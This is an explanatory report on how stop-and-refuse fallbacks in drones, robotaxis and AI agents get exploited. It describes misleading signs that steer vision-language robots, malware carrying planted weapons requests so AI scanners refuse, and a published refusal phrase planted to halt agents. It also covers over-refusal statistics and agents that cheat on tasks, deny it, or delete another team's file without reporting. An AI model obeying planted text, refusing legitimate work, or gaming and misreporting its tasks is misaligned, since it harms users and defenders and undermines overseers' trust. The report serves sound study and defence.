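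Attackers can also force a drone to land by exploiting rules meant to keep it out of forbidden airspace. Noh and colleagues describe a 2015 demonstration in which researchers made a DJI drone land by sending it a false position inside a no-fly zone. Landing is a sensible response to entering forbidden airspace, but the drone was actually over an area where it was allowed to fly.

### Signs that give orders

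Newer drones and robots may also treat writing they see as a command. Some experimental systems use a vision-language model, a type of AI that interprets images and text together, to handle situations that programmers didn't foresee. The model uses the camera images, including any writing in them, to produce a decision in words, which a conventional controller carries out.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that use misleading signs. The attacker never touches the machine, but can practice beforehand on the model the machine uses and knows the instructions its developers gave it. In simulation, the signs succeeded up to 72.8% of the time against a drone making an emergency landing, 81.8% against a driving system and 95.5% against a drone tracking an object. On a real robotic vehicle, they succeeded at least 87% of the time.

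These figures measure how often the attacker got the decision they wanted, which was not always a stop. In the driving example, the sign made the system proceed when it should have waited for pedestrians. But Burbano and colleagues say an attacker might also aim to slow a machine down or make it abandon its task. They give the example of a police drone that reads a sign while following a getaway car, gives up the chase and reboots in midair.

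Some signs with written orders failed completely, and a change of color could decide whether the same word worked. Burbano and colleagues therefore used a computer search to find effective combinations of wording and appearance. A developer could reduce the danger by making the model ignore writing. That might suit a drone looking for a place to land, but it wouldn't work for a car, which has to obey road signs.

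## Can a software agent's habit of refusing or stopping be used against it?

Software agents work mainly with text, much of it written by strangers, and some text makes them stop. Anyone who can put a few such words in a web page, a program or a shared document may be able to interrupt an agent that reads it. In 2026, malware authors tried this against AI tools that check code for malware. Other people had already used a similar trick to annoy the operators of AI agents or to keep AI readers off their websites.

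### How an agent comes to stop

Most of these agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model may decline a task because its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. A separate classifier, which sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, may also end the response, whatever the model was about to write. Or the agent may wait for someone to approve its next step, such as a payment. (Agents sometimes halt to protect a score too, but that needs no outsider.)

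A classifier can stop a model that is working correctly. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes tests at the security company JFrog in which models began to point out malicious code, but the classifier then erased the unfinished analysis and replaced it with a refusal.

Waiting for approval has the same weakness as remote assistance for robotaxis. ESET, another security company, warned that attackers could steer agents toward actions that need human review and exploit the delay. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some commercial coding agents now have a second model approve routine actions. An attacker can stall this second model too, with text that makes its analysis take much longer than usual.

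The software around a model can easily miss a refusal. According to spokes-wiki's *Claude API* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's documentation, when a classifier ends a response from the company's model Claude, the reply carries the same status code as a successful request. The refusal is recorded in a separate field, so a program that checks only for errors would treat the job as finished. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, points out that an automated audit could end this way before running any checks.

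### Why reading is enough

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one run of text, and can't reliably tell where one ends and the other begins. It may mistake bomb-making instructions in a document for a request, which a person reading the same document wouldn't do. Planting text that a model will treat as an instruction is called prompt injection. The attacker usually wants the model to do something its operator wouldn't allow, and so has to get past its safety training. An attacker who only wants a refusal can plant text that triggers the safety training, such as those bomb-making instructions.

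Harmless text can also cause refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models learn to refuse the innocent parts of the harmful requests they saw in training. A model trained to refuse a question about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents may also refuse one about opening a cabinet and retrieving documents legally. The paper also found that rewording such questions to be less like the training examples reduced the refusals.

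Legitimate security requests are especially prone to being refused because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending computer systems in an American college competition. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

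The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they were authorized to do the work, but only 13.7% after the researchers removed the explanation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorization with people trying to trick them. An operator who tells an agent that it is an authorized malware analyst may therefore make it more likely to refuse.

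It would be difficult to build a classifier that ignores forbidden topics only when they appear in a file the model is supposed to inspect, because a user could also put a real request for weapon designs in a file and ask the model to answer it. The classifier would have to determine what the user wanted done with the text, which is harder than deciding whether a cardboard box is in the road.

### Malware that asked for weapons

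In June 2026, the security company Socket found malware in packages on PyPI, a public collection of Python code. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the malware stole passwords, access keys and other secrets from developers' computers. The attackers had infected several genuine bioinformatics tools and added fake packages with slightly misspelled names of popular ones. The wider campaign had affected 473 package files since the start of the month.

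The malicious program opened with a long comment, which is text that a computer skips when it runs the code. The comment contained fake instructions to an AI model and a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. The attackers wanted the model to refuse, because it would then stop before analyzing the malicious code below and give no verdict on the file. Cohen contrasts this with the more familiar trick of planting a message that the file is safe, which is meant to get the model to clear it.

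Cohen gave a sample from the same family of malware to several AI systems. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis in every setup, including the chatbot, the programming interface and a coding agent. Google's Gemini blocked it through the programming interface, but the Gemini chatbot detected the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the whole sample and reported both the malware and the planted text. The result depended less on the model's capability than on whether a classifier blocked the analysis.

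Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reported that one person's chat with Claude Fable 5 also paused on the file. According to the article, the trick is unlikely to be widely effective because companies probably configure malware scanners more carefully than a chat window. Socket's researchers, quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), thought the danger was mainly to systems that rely on a language model first. Older methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching how the code behaves, still worked.

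A second case, discovered by ESET, became public in August (Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*). A Russia-aligned group had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon into a script it used against a target in Ukraine. ESET took this as a sign that the group expected the target's defenses to include an AI system. The group's malware had also checked for conventional analysis tools.

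These cases show that attackers thought the trick was worth adding a few lines of text, and Cohen's tests show that it can stop some current systems. None of these accounts shows how many infections the trick caused or identifies a victim who installed the malware because a scanner had refused to read it.

### A phrase that ended conversations

The earlier case began with a testing tool, a phrase Anthropic had published that made Claude end its response. Developers could use it to check how their software handled a refusal without writing a forbidden request. *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on an AI agent's blog (clawtom, 2026), compares the phrase to the harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately detect so that people can test a scanner without real malware.

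The phrase also worked when it came from a stranger. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and shared chats among the places where someone could plant it. One copy could cause refusals long after the attacker had left. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warned developers to remove or change the refused part of a conversation before continuing, because Claude would otherwise keep refusing. Software that saved the whole conversation and resent it each time would therefore keep getting refusals until someone edited that part.

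Someone left the phrase on clawtom's Wikipedia talk page, apparently as a test. According to the blog, the agent's session ended every time its scheduled program fetched the page. Frichette writes that a user could also plant the phrase in their own conversation to stop an automated compliance check, or use it to find out whether a service runs on Claude.

Aphyr, a blogger tired of AI-generated spam, added the phrase to every page of a personal website. In Aphyr's tests, it worked only when formatted as computer code, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page, so changes could take days to take effect. This use is easier to sympathize with, since website owners have some claim to decide who reads their pages. But the phrase would also have stopped Claude from summarizing a post for someone who asked, and it probably did little to stop spammers who used other models.

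Programmers may want to keep AI models away from their code for similar reasons. *Acoda* (2026) tested adding a fake security hole, a warning and an instruction not to analyze the code. Two small models each examined ten samples three times, and both refused in some of the trials, but fewer than half.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the phrase by May 2026. The fix was fairly easy because the phrase protected nobody from harm. The malware that appeared in June relied on forbidden subjects instead, and Anthropic can't simply make Claude stop refusing requests for help with nuclear weapons. This method is somewhat less reliable for attackers because, as Olejnik notes, refusals caused by ordinary words depend on context and on the developer's policy.

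### How reliably can an attacker cause a refusal?

Most research on safeguards asks how harmful requests get past them. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a study first released in 2024, asked how an attacker could make them block harmless ones. In its main scenario, the attacker tampers with a template, the standard text that a user's software adds to every request. If *f* is 1 when the safeguard blocks a request and 0 when it doesn't, the attacker wants to replace the template *t* with an altered version *t*′ so that, for every safe request *u*,

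*f*(*u* + *t*) = 0 and *f*(*u* + *t*′) = 1

Zhang and colleagues started with an obviously harmful sentence and used a program to repeatedly swap and delete words, keeping shorter and less recognizable versions that still caused safe requests to be blocked. For Llama Guard 3, an open safeguard model whose inner workings they could inspect, they found strings of about 30 characters that made it block more than 97% of safe requests when added at the end.

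Attackers usually can't inspect a commercial model. Attacks developed using only the models' replies blocked about 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3, 53% on GPT-3.5 and under 16% on GPT-4o. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 almost never worked on GPT-4o. Two existing defenses reduced the attack's success, but they also cut the safeguard's detection of unsafe requests to below 30%.

The attacker in that scenario already has access to the user's software. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) needed only to add documents to a collection that a model consulted before answering questions. Each document contained a forbidden question and an instruction to answer it instead of the user's. With one document for each targeted question, GPT-4 refused about 79% of the questions from one test set but about 25% of those from two others.

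All of those models are now old, and results for newer ones conflict. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in March and April 2026. Inert text in the code, including weapons-related strings, had no effect in all seven tests. The model identified it as dead code or prompt injection and carried on. When readable code contained functions that worked like real malware, the model refused in all three runs.

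The wording of the request also affected refusals. Opus 4.6 never refused to work on one harmless program when asked normally, but refused in all five runs when the request described the task as security work. The samples are small, and Guzmán Lorenzo detected refusals by searching for words such as "malware", which could count a helpful warning as a refusal. A manual check of ten replies found no such errors.

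In Cohen's tests, published in mid-June, planted weapons text stopped every Claude setup. The planted text was different, and the models or their classifiers may have been too. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 with deliberately cautious safeguards, which it expected to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Users soon complained about refusals of innocuous prompts (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). A cautious classifier can therefore still stop a model that has become better at recognizing planted text.

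### What should happen when a scanner gives no answer?

Suppose a security team uses a language model to scan 1,000 new packages a day, of which five are malicious. The model normally catches four of these. It also refuses to analyze 20 harmless packages, perhaps because they contain security tools. The attackers then add text to all five malicious packages, which makes the model refuse to analyze them.

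If the system fails open, a package passes when the scanner gives no answer. A few lines of text are then enough to get all five malicious packages through instead of one. The 20 harmless packages also pass, and nobody notices a problem.

If the system fails closed, it holds all 25 packages for a person to examine. The trick then works against the malware authors, because the held packages include the one the model would have missed. At 20 minutes per package, the review takes one analyst a little over eight hours.

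But failing closed helps anyone who wants to cause delays. Someone who uploads 200 harmless packages with the same text creates another 67 hours of work. A saboteur could also slip the text into a popular project and hold up its next update, which might contain an urgent security fix. If the backlog grows, the team may start approving packages without looking closely, which again helps the malware authors.

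| If the scanner refuses | Who gains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The package passes | Malware authors | People who install it |
| A person must review it | Saboteurs who want delays | Analysts, and programmers waiting for updates |
| A different check runs | Only attackers who can defeat both checks | The team that pays for the second check |

Security researchers recommend checking a file another way when a model refuses to assess it. Cohen argues that a refusal is a missing result and must not count as a pass, so the file should go to a conventional scanner, an isolated test computer or a person. ESET also wants a lack of output to trigger further checks, and thinks no model should decide alone that code is safe. Olejnik would label the file "assessment incomplete" and check it again without a language model.

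If conventional rules could settle 20 of the 25 packages, the analyst would have less than two hours of work. Cohen lists several signs that would have exposed the June malware without AI. One was a program that ran automatically during installation, in a package that should have contained only type definitions. The planted text is also suspicious, since ordinary software has little reason to contain a message to an AI analyst. A team could use that text to reject most of the 200 nuisance packages at once, though some collections of AI safety tests contain such text legitimately.

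The second check has to be different enough from the first. In Cohen's tests, a team that switched from Claude to Gemini's programming interface would have been blocked twice, but ChatGPT would have found the malware. Anthropic has adopted a form of this approach. It announced in June that requests flagged by Fable 5's safeguards would visibly fall back to another of its models, Opus 4.8 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Conventional checks have weaknesses too. Tom's Hardware reported that the malware could erase itself if it detected an isolated test computer.

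The last check may also give no answer, and the team must then choose whether to pass or hold the file. Zhou and colleagues faced the same choice when they considered putting a time limit on a checking model. For new packages, holding is usually better, because a late installation does less harm than stolen passwords. Urgent security fixes are an exception, so a team might put those at the front of the analyst's queue.

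### Halted programs and halted cars

As with vehicles, the triggers are easy to create, the stop can be predictable, and someone other than the attacker is usually the one harmed. Like a box left beside the road, planted text keeps working after the attacker has gone. It also reaches further, since one web page can stop many agents in different places.

The main difference from a driverless taxi is that a halted program is usually harmless, because it doesn't trap a passenger or block traffic. A user whose agent refuses to summarize a page loses a few minutes and can try another model, while a passenger in a blocked taxi can't switch cars without getting out.

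Stopping a program is dangerous when something depends on it. Campbell and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to detect a break-in, analyze the malware and secure the damaged system. If it refuses partway through, the system may stay exposed while the agent reports that the work is done. A human defender could rephrase the request or do the job by hand, but if the agent is working alone at night, there may be nobody to notice that it has stopped.

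## Can a system follow its fallback rule and still defeat the rule's purpose?

A cautious rule can fail without an attacker. Software that earns a good score by stopping may learn to stop when it should keep going, and a company that can satisfy a regulator by having its system stop has less reason to build a better one. In these cases the system or its maker finds the weakness, rather than an outsider as in the attacks described so far, so the remedies differ. For example, a better scoring rule can teach a program not to stay parked forever, but it won't help when someone blocks a taxi by standing in front of it.

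### The program that paused Tetris

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

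The example closest to a fallback comes from a program Tom Murphy wrote in 2013, which learned to play Nintendo games from a short recording of a person playing. It found numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise during the recording, then searched for button presses that made them rise further. It did well at Super Mario Bros. but terribly at Tetris. Placing a piece earned a few points, which is probably why the program piled pieces up carelessly and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

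Pausing was a good move by the program's own measure, because playing on meant losing and waiting carried no penalty. Murphy suspected that a paused game could even count as modest progress, because a few numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. During development, he sometimes saw every plan under consideration turn into pressing no buttons, so he had to cap the weight that this option could receive.

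Pausing worked well in another game, Bubble Bobble. When its character was in danger, the program paused for about a thousand frames until its search happened to find a good plan, then resumed and killed three monsters. Pausing is a reasonable fallback if a better option is likely to turn up and the system then takes it. A robotaxi that stops at a confusing junction can benefit in the same way if remote advice arrives within a minute, but if the advice never arrives, the car stays stuck, as the program did in Tetris. The traffic around the car also keeps moving while it waits, whereas pausing a game stops everything in it.

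### When standing still scores best

Engineers can train driving software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Suppose each unit of progress earns 1, a trip is 10 units long and a collision costs 100. A parked car earns 0. If *p* is the chance of a collision on the trip, and the car keeps its progress reward either way, the expected reward for driving is

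10 − 100*p*

| Chance of a collision | Expected reward for driving | Higher-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | Drive |
| 10% | 0 | No difference |
| 50% | −40 | Stay parked |

No competent driver comes near 10%, but a program at the start of its training steers almost at random and crashes constantly. Staying parked may score higher than anything else it has tried. Once it stops moving, it gets no practice, so it never becomes good enough to score higher by driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "conservative local optimum of not moving", meaning that any small change to the program's behavior lowers its score, although much better behavior is possible.

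A smaller penalty would get the car moving, but the penalty in this example is already far too small. If a unit is a kilometer, driving gains points overall as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 kilometers, and no passenger would accept a crash rate near that limit. A designer who wanted at most one crash in a million kilometers would need a penalty of a million. A car that was still learning and crashed every kilometer would then lose almost a million points per kilometer, and would quickly learn to stay parked.

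Knox and colleagues used published rewards to score a car that stays parked and one that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated how often a car could crash before parking scored better than driving. Even the strictest reward scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. So in this sample, rewards that encouraged recklessness were a bigger problem than rewards that encouraged too much caution.

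One reason may be how researchers chose these rewards. Researchers behind eight papers described the process to Knox and colleagues, and all of them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. If a car stays in its parking space, researchers may be tempted to lower the penalty for crashes. Knox and colleagues would rather start with a program that already drives fairly well, or train with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

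### Cars that learned to wait

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some simulated cars learned to wait through green lights when trained with a popular reward called Roach. At every moment, this reward compared the car's speed, position and direction with ideal values set by handwritten rules. The ideal speed at a red light is zero, so a car waiting there collected reward continuously. Lights in the simulator were red for a long time and green only briefly, and a car that stayed put through the green could collect more reward at the next red. Many of these cars later dropped the habit, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

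The problem got worse when Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the amount of driving the program used for each adjustment. On many routes the car hardly drove, because a stationary car in the right place, facing the right way, lost reward only for its speed. The car's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, fell from 34 to 2 out of 100.

Their replacement pays for progress along the route and nothing else. The reward at each step is

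*r* = *c* × *m* − *T*

where *c* is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step, and *m* is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the car breaks a lesser rule, such as a speed limit. A collision or a run red light ends the trip, and *T* then subtracts one point. The whole route is worth 100 points, so there is no endless supply of reward for waiting.

This also deals with the beginner's problem. A beginner that crashes loses little more than one point, because it was unlikely to get much further. A skilled car that crashes halfway loses the 50 points it would probably have earned on the rest of the route. The effective penalty therefore grows as the driving improves, without anyone adjusting it.

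With the larger amount of driving per adjustment, the new reward scored 38, compared with 2 for the old one, and a version trained on 30 times as much driving reached 64. With the smaller amount, the new reward scored 21 and Roach scored 34, so removing the reward for waiting was not enough without plenty of practice. The software received the exact positions of everything around it, so these results don't show how well the method works with real sensors.

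Other researchers have prevented freezing in cruder ways. The reward in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) consists only of penalties, which by default begin when the car comes within a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. A car parked with enough space around it therefore gets the best possible score, zero. The software learned to drive because its developers also trained it to imitate human drivers. Jaeger and colleagues point out that with this reward alone, a car would do best never to move if the traffic around it reacts to what it does.

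*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave its simulated car a minimum speed above zero because "standing still is an excellent method for avoiding collisions". A minimum speed is fine in a simulator, but a real car has to be able to stop.

Software can also freeze when its reward is not at fault. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an "inertia problem" in cars trained to copy recordings of human driving. In most recordings, a car that is stopped, for instance at a red light, is still stopped a moment later. The software learns to treat low speed as a reason not to accelerate, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again. According to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), researchers have responded by also training the software to predict the car's speed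 and by adding recordings in which the car recovers from unusual situations. This is not specification gaming, because the software gains nothing by stopping. A frozen car is therefore weak evidence of a bad reward until someone has checked how the software learned.

### Stopping at other people's expense

Stopping a car can also raise a system's score by speeding up other traffic, even though it strands the car's passengers. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated highway where learned software controlled cars merging from a ramp. The goal was to shorten the average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small neural networks merged the cars, which slowed other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp and kept them there, which raised the average speed by letting highway traffic move faster, but the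 passengers on the ramp never arrived.

Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 travel at 20 meters per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays put and the others travel at 25, the average across all 21 cars is 500/21, or about 23.8. That is almost a fifth higher, even though the waiting car never completes its trip.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. Five led to worse results on the true goal, and in four of those the decline came suddenly as the networks grew. Testing a small network may therefore not show what a larger one will do. They also trained software on an airplane game with a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some versions exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it survived.

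In an earlier experiment, reported in *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018), an autonomous vehicle learned to keep other cars from entering the simulator on one of two routes. Traffic on the other route could then go extremely fast, and the cars stuck outside did not count. The researchers added penalties for stationary or nearly stationary vehicles.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers pick such measures because they match the real goal under the behavior the designers have in mind. For example, when cars drive roughly as humans do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The paper calls it reward hacking when software pursues a measure like this and does worse on the real goal than the ordinary behavior would have done.

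Their remedy is to subtract reward when the software departs from that ordinary behavior. They compare the situations the car ends up in as well as its actions, because a car that brakes slightly too readily may do nothing unusual at any given moment, yet end up parked on a ramp where human drivers almost never park. The method improved results on the true goal in all the settings they tested. It seems less suited to emergencies, since driving through a city full of dark traffic lights is already far from ordinary.

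### Why doing nothing is not neutral

Research on side effects faces a related problem. A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase if its instructions don't mention the vase. One solution is to penalize the robot for any difference between what happens and what would have happened if it had done nothing. This requires a definition of doing nothing, called the baseline.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how much an action reduces what is still possible afterward. If *R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the agent can get from situation *x* to situation *s*, and *N* is the number of possible situations, the penalty is based on

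*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(actual, *s*), 0)

The sum covers every situation *s*. Breaking the vase makes every situation with an intact vase unreachable, so *d* rises. If the robot's action leaves every situation at least as reachable as inaction would have, *d* is zero. "Stepwise" means that each action is compared with what would happen if the robot did nothing from that moment on.

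Doing nothing is usually harmless for a robot standing in a room, but a car on a bend leaves the road if the agent driving it doesn't steer. If side effects are measured against doing nothing, the agent may face no penalty for hitting a fence, because the car would have hit it anyway. The paper acknowledges this problem, which applies to any side effect that inaction would also have caused. It suggests a better baseline for a car, such as following the road, but notes that this is hard to define in a way that works for other tasks.

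Braking to a stop avoids the fence but can block other vehicles, such as an ambulance behind a robotaxi that has stopped in a live lane. If "nothing" means the robotaxi staying where it is, the ambulance is equally stuck in the baseline and in reality, so *d* is zero however long the robotaxi waits. If the baseline is a car that moves with the traffic, *d* includes the ambulance's delay from the first minute.

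For a vehicle already on the road, a competent driver's behavior is probably a fairer baseline than standing still. Smith uses this comparison to judge a car that pauses in a live lane, by asking whether a human driver would pause there too. This baseline is vaguer than "do nothing", but under it an obstruction doesn't count as harmless merely because the car causing it is stationary.

### What companies and regulators count

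A regulator's measure of success affects a company much as a reward affects software. Without a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition (MRC), almost any stop counts as a success, so a company has less reason to pay for a better one. A stop may also count as a success when someone has trapped the car on purpose, so the measure gives the company no incentive to make trapping harder.

In California's disengagement reports, a company's results could depend heavily on what it decided to count. Companies testing autonomous cars had to report each time the autonomous mode switched off or a safety driver took over, if a failure or safe operation required it. People then compared companies by miles per disengagement, but someone had to judge whether each takeover had been necessary. Suppose a safety driver takes over 20 times in 10,000 miles. If the company counts every takeover, it reports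 500 miles per disengagement. If it decides that only four were necessary, it reports 2,500 for the same car.

Knox and colleagues also note that miles per disengagement doesn't account for how difficult the roads were, which version of the software was driving or how serious the outcome would have been without the takeover. It also depends on the safety driver's habits. A nervous driver takes over early, which prevents collisions but lowers the miles per disengagement, while a driver who waits to see what the car will do raises that figure but may allow more collisions. Knox and colleagues suggest reading miles per disengagement together with the collision figure.

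Counts of disengagements and collisions can both miss an unnecessary stop. If a car halts in traffic and waits for remote advice, with its autonomous mode still on and nobody taking the wheel, it has neither disengaged nor collided. A company that looked only at these two figures would have reason to prefer a car that stopped whenever it was unsure.

Measures based only on crashes have the same gap, since they leave out the people a stopped car delays. Pan and colleagues describe a similar mistake in which a city monitors traffic only on its highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets. Smith argues that places like San Francisco and Austin in effect subsidize driverless cars through the work of their emergency crews. The city pays for the time a firefighter spends moving a stalled robotaxi, but the company's crash rate doesn't include it.

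Crashes are still the most important thing to count, since a death is far worse than most delays. Companies also lose money on some of their stops, through passenger complaints, towing bills and lost fares. Waymo made its cars more assertive even though its crash record gave it no obvious reason to. Commercial pressure therefore discourages needless stopping, but mainly when it affects the company's own customers, and much less when it affects a patient waiting for an ambulance.

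### Tests that an idle agent can pass

Scores for software agents have had the same flaw. τ-bench, a widely used test, has an agent act as a customer service worker for an airline or a shop, and checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. In some tasks the agent should refuse, for example when a customer wants a refund on a nonrefundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, as it also does if the agent never responds. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

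*Designing for Doubt* (2026) reports that the idle agent beat GPT-4o, then a leading model, by this measure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing still satisfied 5 of 115 retail tasks. To catch the idle agent, the test would also have to check whether the agent told the customer there would be no refund.

Many tests have the opposite fault and give no credit for a justified pause. An agent that lacks information can ask for it, which takes time and may leave the task unfinished, or it can guess and perhaps get full marks. *Designing for Doubt* cites earlier work showing that graders for web agents gave the same zero to an agent that declined to act as to one that leaked a user's credit card. Developers who train agents on such scores may teach them to guess when they should ask. Rewarding agents more for stopping would not fix this, because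 the score has to depend on whether the stop was justified.

### Deliberate gaming or honest ambiguity?

A score usually can't show whether anyone meant to exploit the scoring. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to summarize a chapter. The agent read the file, then stopped without submitting anything. The scoring software marked the submission invalid but still gave it a perfect score. The researchers examined the record of the agent's actions, found no attempt to exploit the test, and blamed the scoring.

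They classified another case differently. An agent had to write a program for Core War, a contest in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. It worked out that the test would play 100 rounds against one opponent at a time and would preserve some memory between rounds. Its program tried two prepared strategies, recorded which one won more often and used that one for the remaining rounds. The task called for a single robust program, but this one depended on the test's exact format.

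In both cases the researchers needed the agent's working record to see what had happened. The equivalent for a carmaker would be design documents and internal messages, which are rarely public. The public evidence about driverless cars is mostly ambiguous. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox openly argued that California should count fewer stops, and the regulator chose a broader definition. Their argument was self-interested, but making it openly is not the same as secretly exploiting a rule. None of the evidence on stranded robotaxis shows that a company made its cars stop more often to improve a safety figure, but this is only moderately reassuring because companies keep much of their stoppage data confidential.

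Knox and colleagues dislike the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they think the terms unfairly blame software for correctly pursuing a flawed objective. Krakovna and colleagues also blame the specification. That seems right for a Tetris program, which had no information about what its author wanted. It is less convincing for companies, whose engineers know why a stop is supposed to be safe, and perhaps for recent AI models, which can often explain the purpose of a task that they are cheating on.

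### How often do current agents game their tasks?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions rates as high as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating rates therefore vary widely among current models, even those from the same company.

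*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This is consistent with Gray Swan's low figures, because a model that cheats in one run out of a hundred still counts as having cheated. The denials are some evidence that the models were not just confused about the rules, although a model's account of its own behavior is not very reliable.

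Gray Swan's definition is broader than specification gaming. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This freed the space but harmed the other team, much as a robotaxi that stalls out of caution delays the drivers behind it.

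These rates don't apply to driverless cars, which run different software under different rules. They also don't measure how often an agent stops *because* stopping scores well. To measure that, a test would need to include tasks in which stopping satisfies the written instructions but leaves someone worse off, and record who that was.

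## How can a fallback be made harder to exploit without making it less safe?

Engineers can try to recognize staged triggers, or they can make each stop less disruptive for the people it affects. Recognizing fakes often achieves little, because a cautious system may have to keep stopping even when nearly all its triggers are fake.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

Suppose a system detects a cue, such as a person close to a car, and must either stop or carry on. Let *p* be the chance that the cue is real, meaning that carrying on would hurt someone. Let *S* be the cost of a needless stop and *H* the cost of ignoring a real hazard. On average, stopping costs (1 − *p*) × *S* and carrying on costs *p* × *H*, so the system should stop when

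*p* > *S* / (*S* + *H*)

If *S* is 1 and *H* is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%.

Now suppose that one cue in ten is real, and that attackers add nine fakes for every original cue. Only 1% of cues are then real, but that is still ten times the 0.1% threshold, so the system should still stop every time. The attackers would have to add about a hundred fakes per original cue before it made sense to carry on. But the system now makes 99 needless stops for each real hazard, up from nine before the attack.

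A fairly good detector would not help. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of real hazards and 90% of false cues. It would label about 89 of the 99 false cues as fake, but also a tenth of the real hazards. The chance that a cue labeled "fake" is real would then be about 0.11%, just above the threshold, so the system should still stop. The detector becomes useful only if it almost never mistakes a real hazard for a fake. Even a perfect detector can't help when a man exploits the fallback by standing in the road, because that hazard is real.

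Cutting the losses from each stop by 90% would bring total losses back to roughly what they were before the attack, even without a detector. It would also leave attackers with less to gain.

If staying put while a rider is being attacked does 200 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold rises sharply, to about 17%. A car should still not drive at a man in front of its bumper, since *p* is then close to 1. But if he is at a side window and the road ahead is clear, the chance of hurting him by leaving might be 5%. That risk is low enough to justify leaving during a serious attack, though far too high to take just to save a minute.

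### Can anyone set these costs?

A fairly natural way to read the figure of 200 is as a 20% chance that the rider will be seriously injured if the car stays, where 1,000 stands for one serious injury. This counts injuries to the rider and the attacker equally, so it doesn't conflict with the EU's ban on valuing people outside the vehicle less. A 20% chance is probably too high for most of the known attacks, in which the reported injuries were minor. At a 2% chance of serious injury, the threshold is only about 2%, and the car with a man at its window should stay.

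People could reasonably disagree about which of these numbers applies, and Kröger and Brettin do not define an acceptable level of risk. They cite research on how people differ in their understanding of words such as "safety" and "risk acceptance". The consequences also depend on information the car may not have, such as whether an ambulance is behind it.

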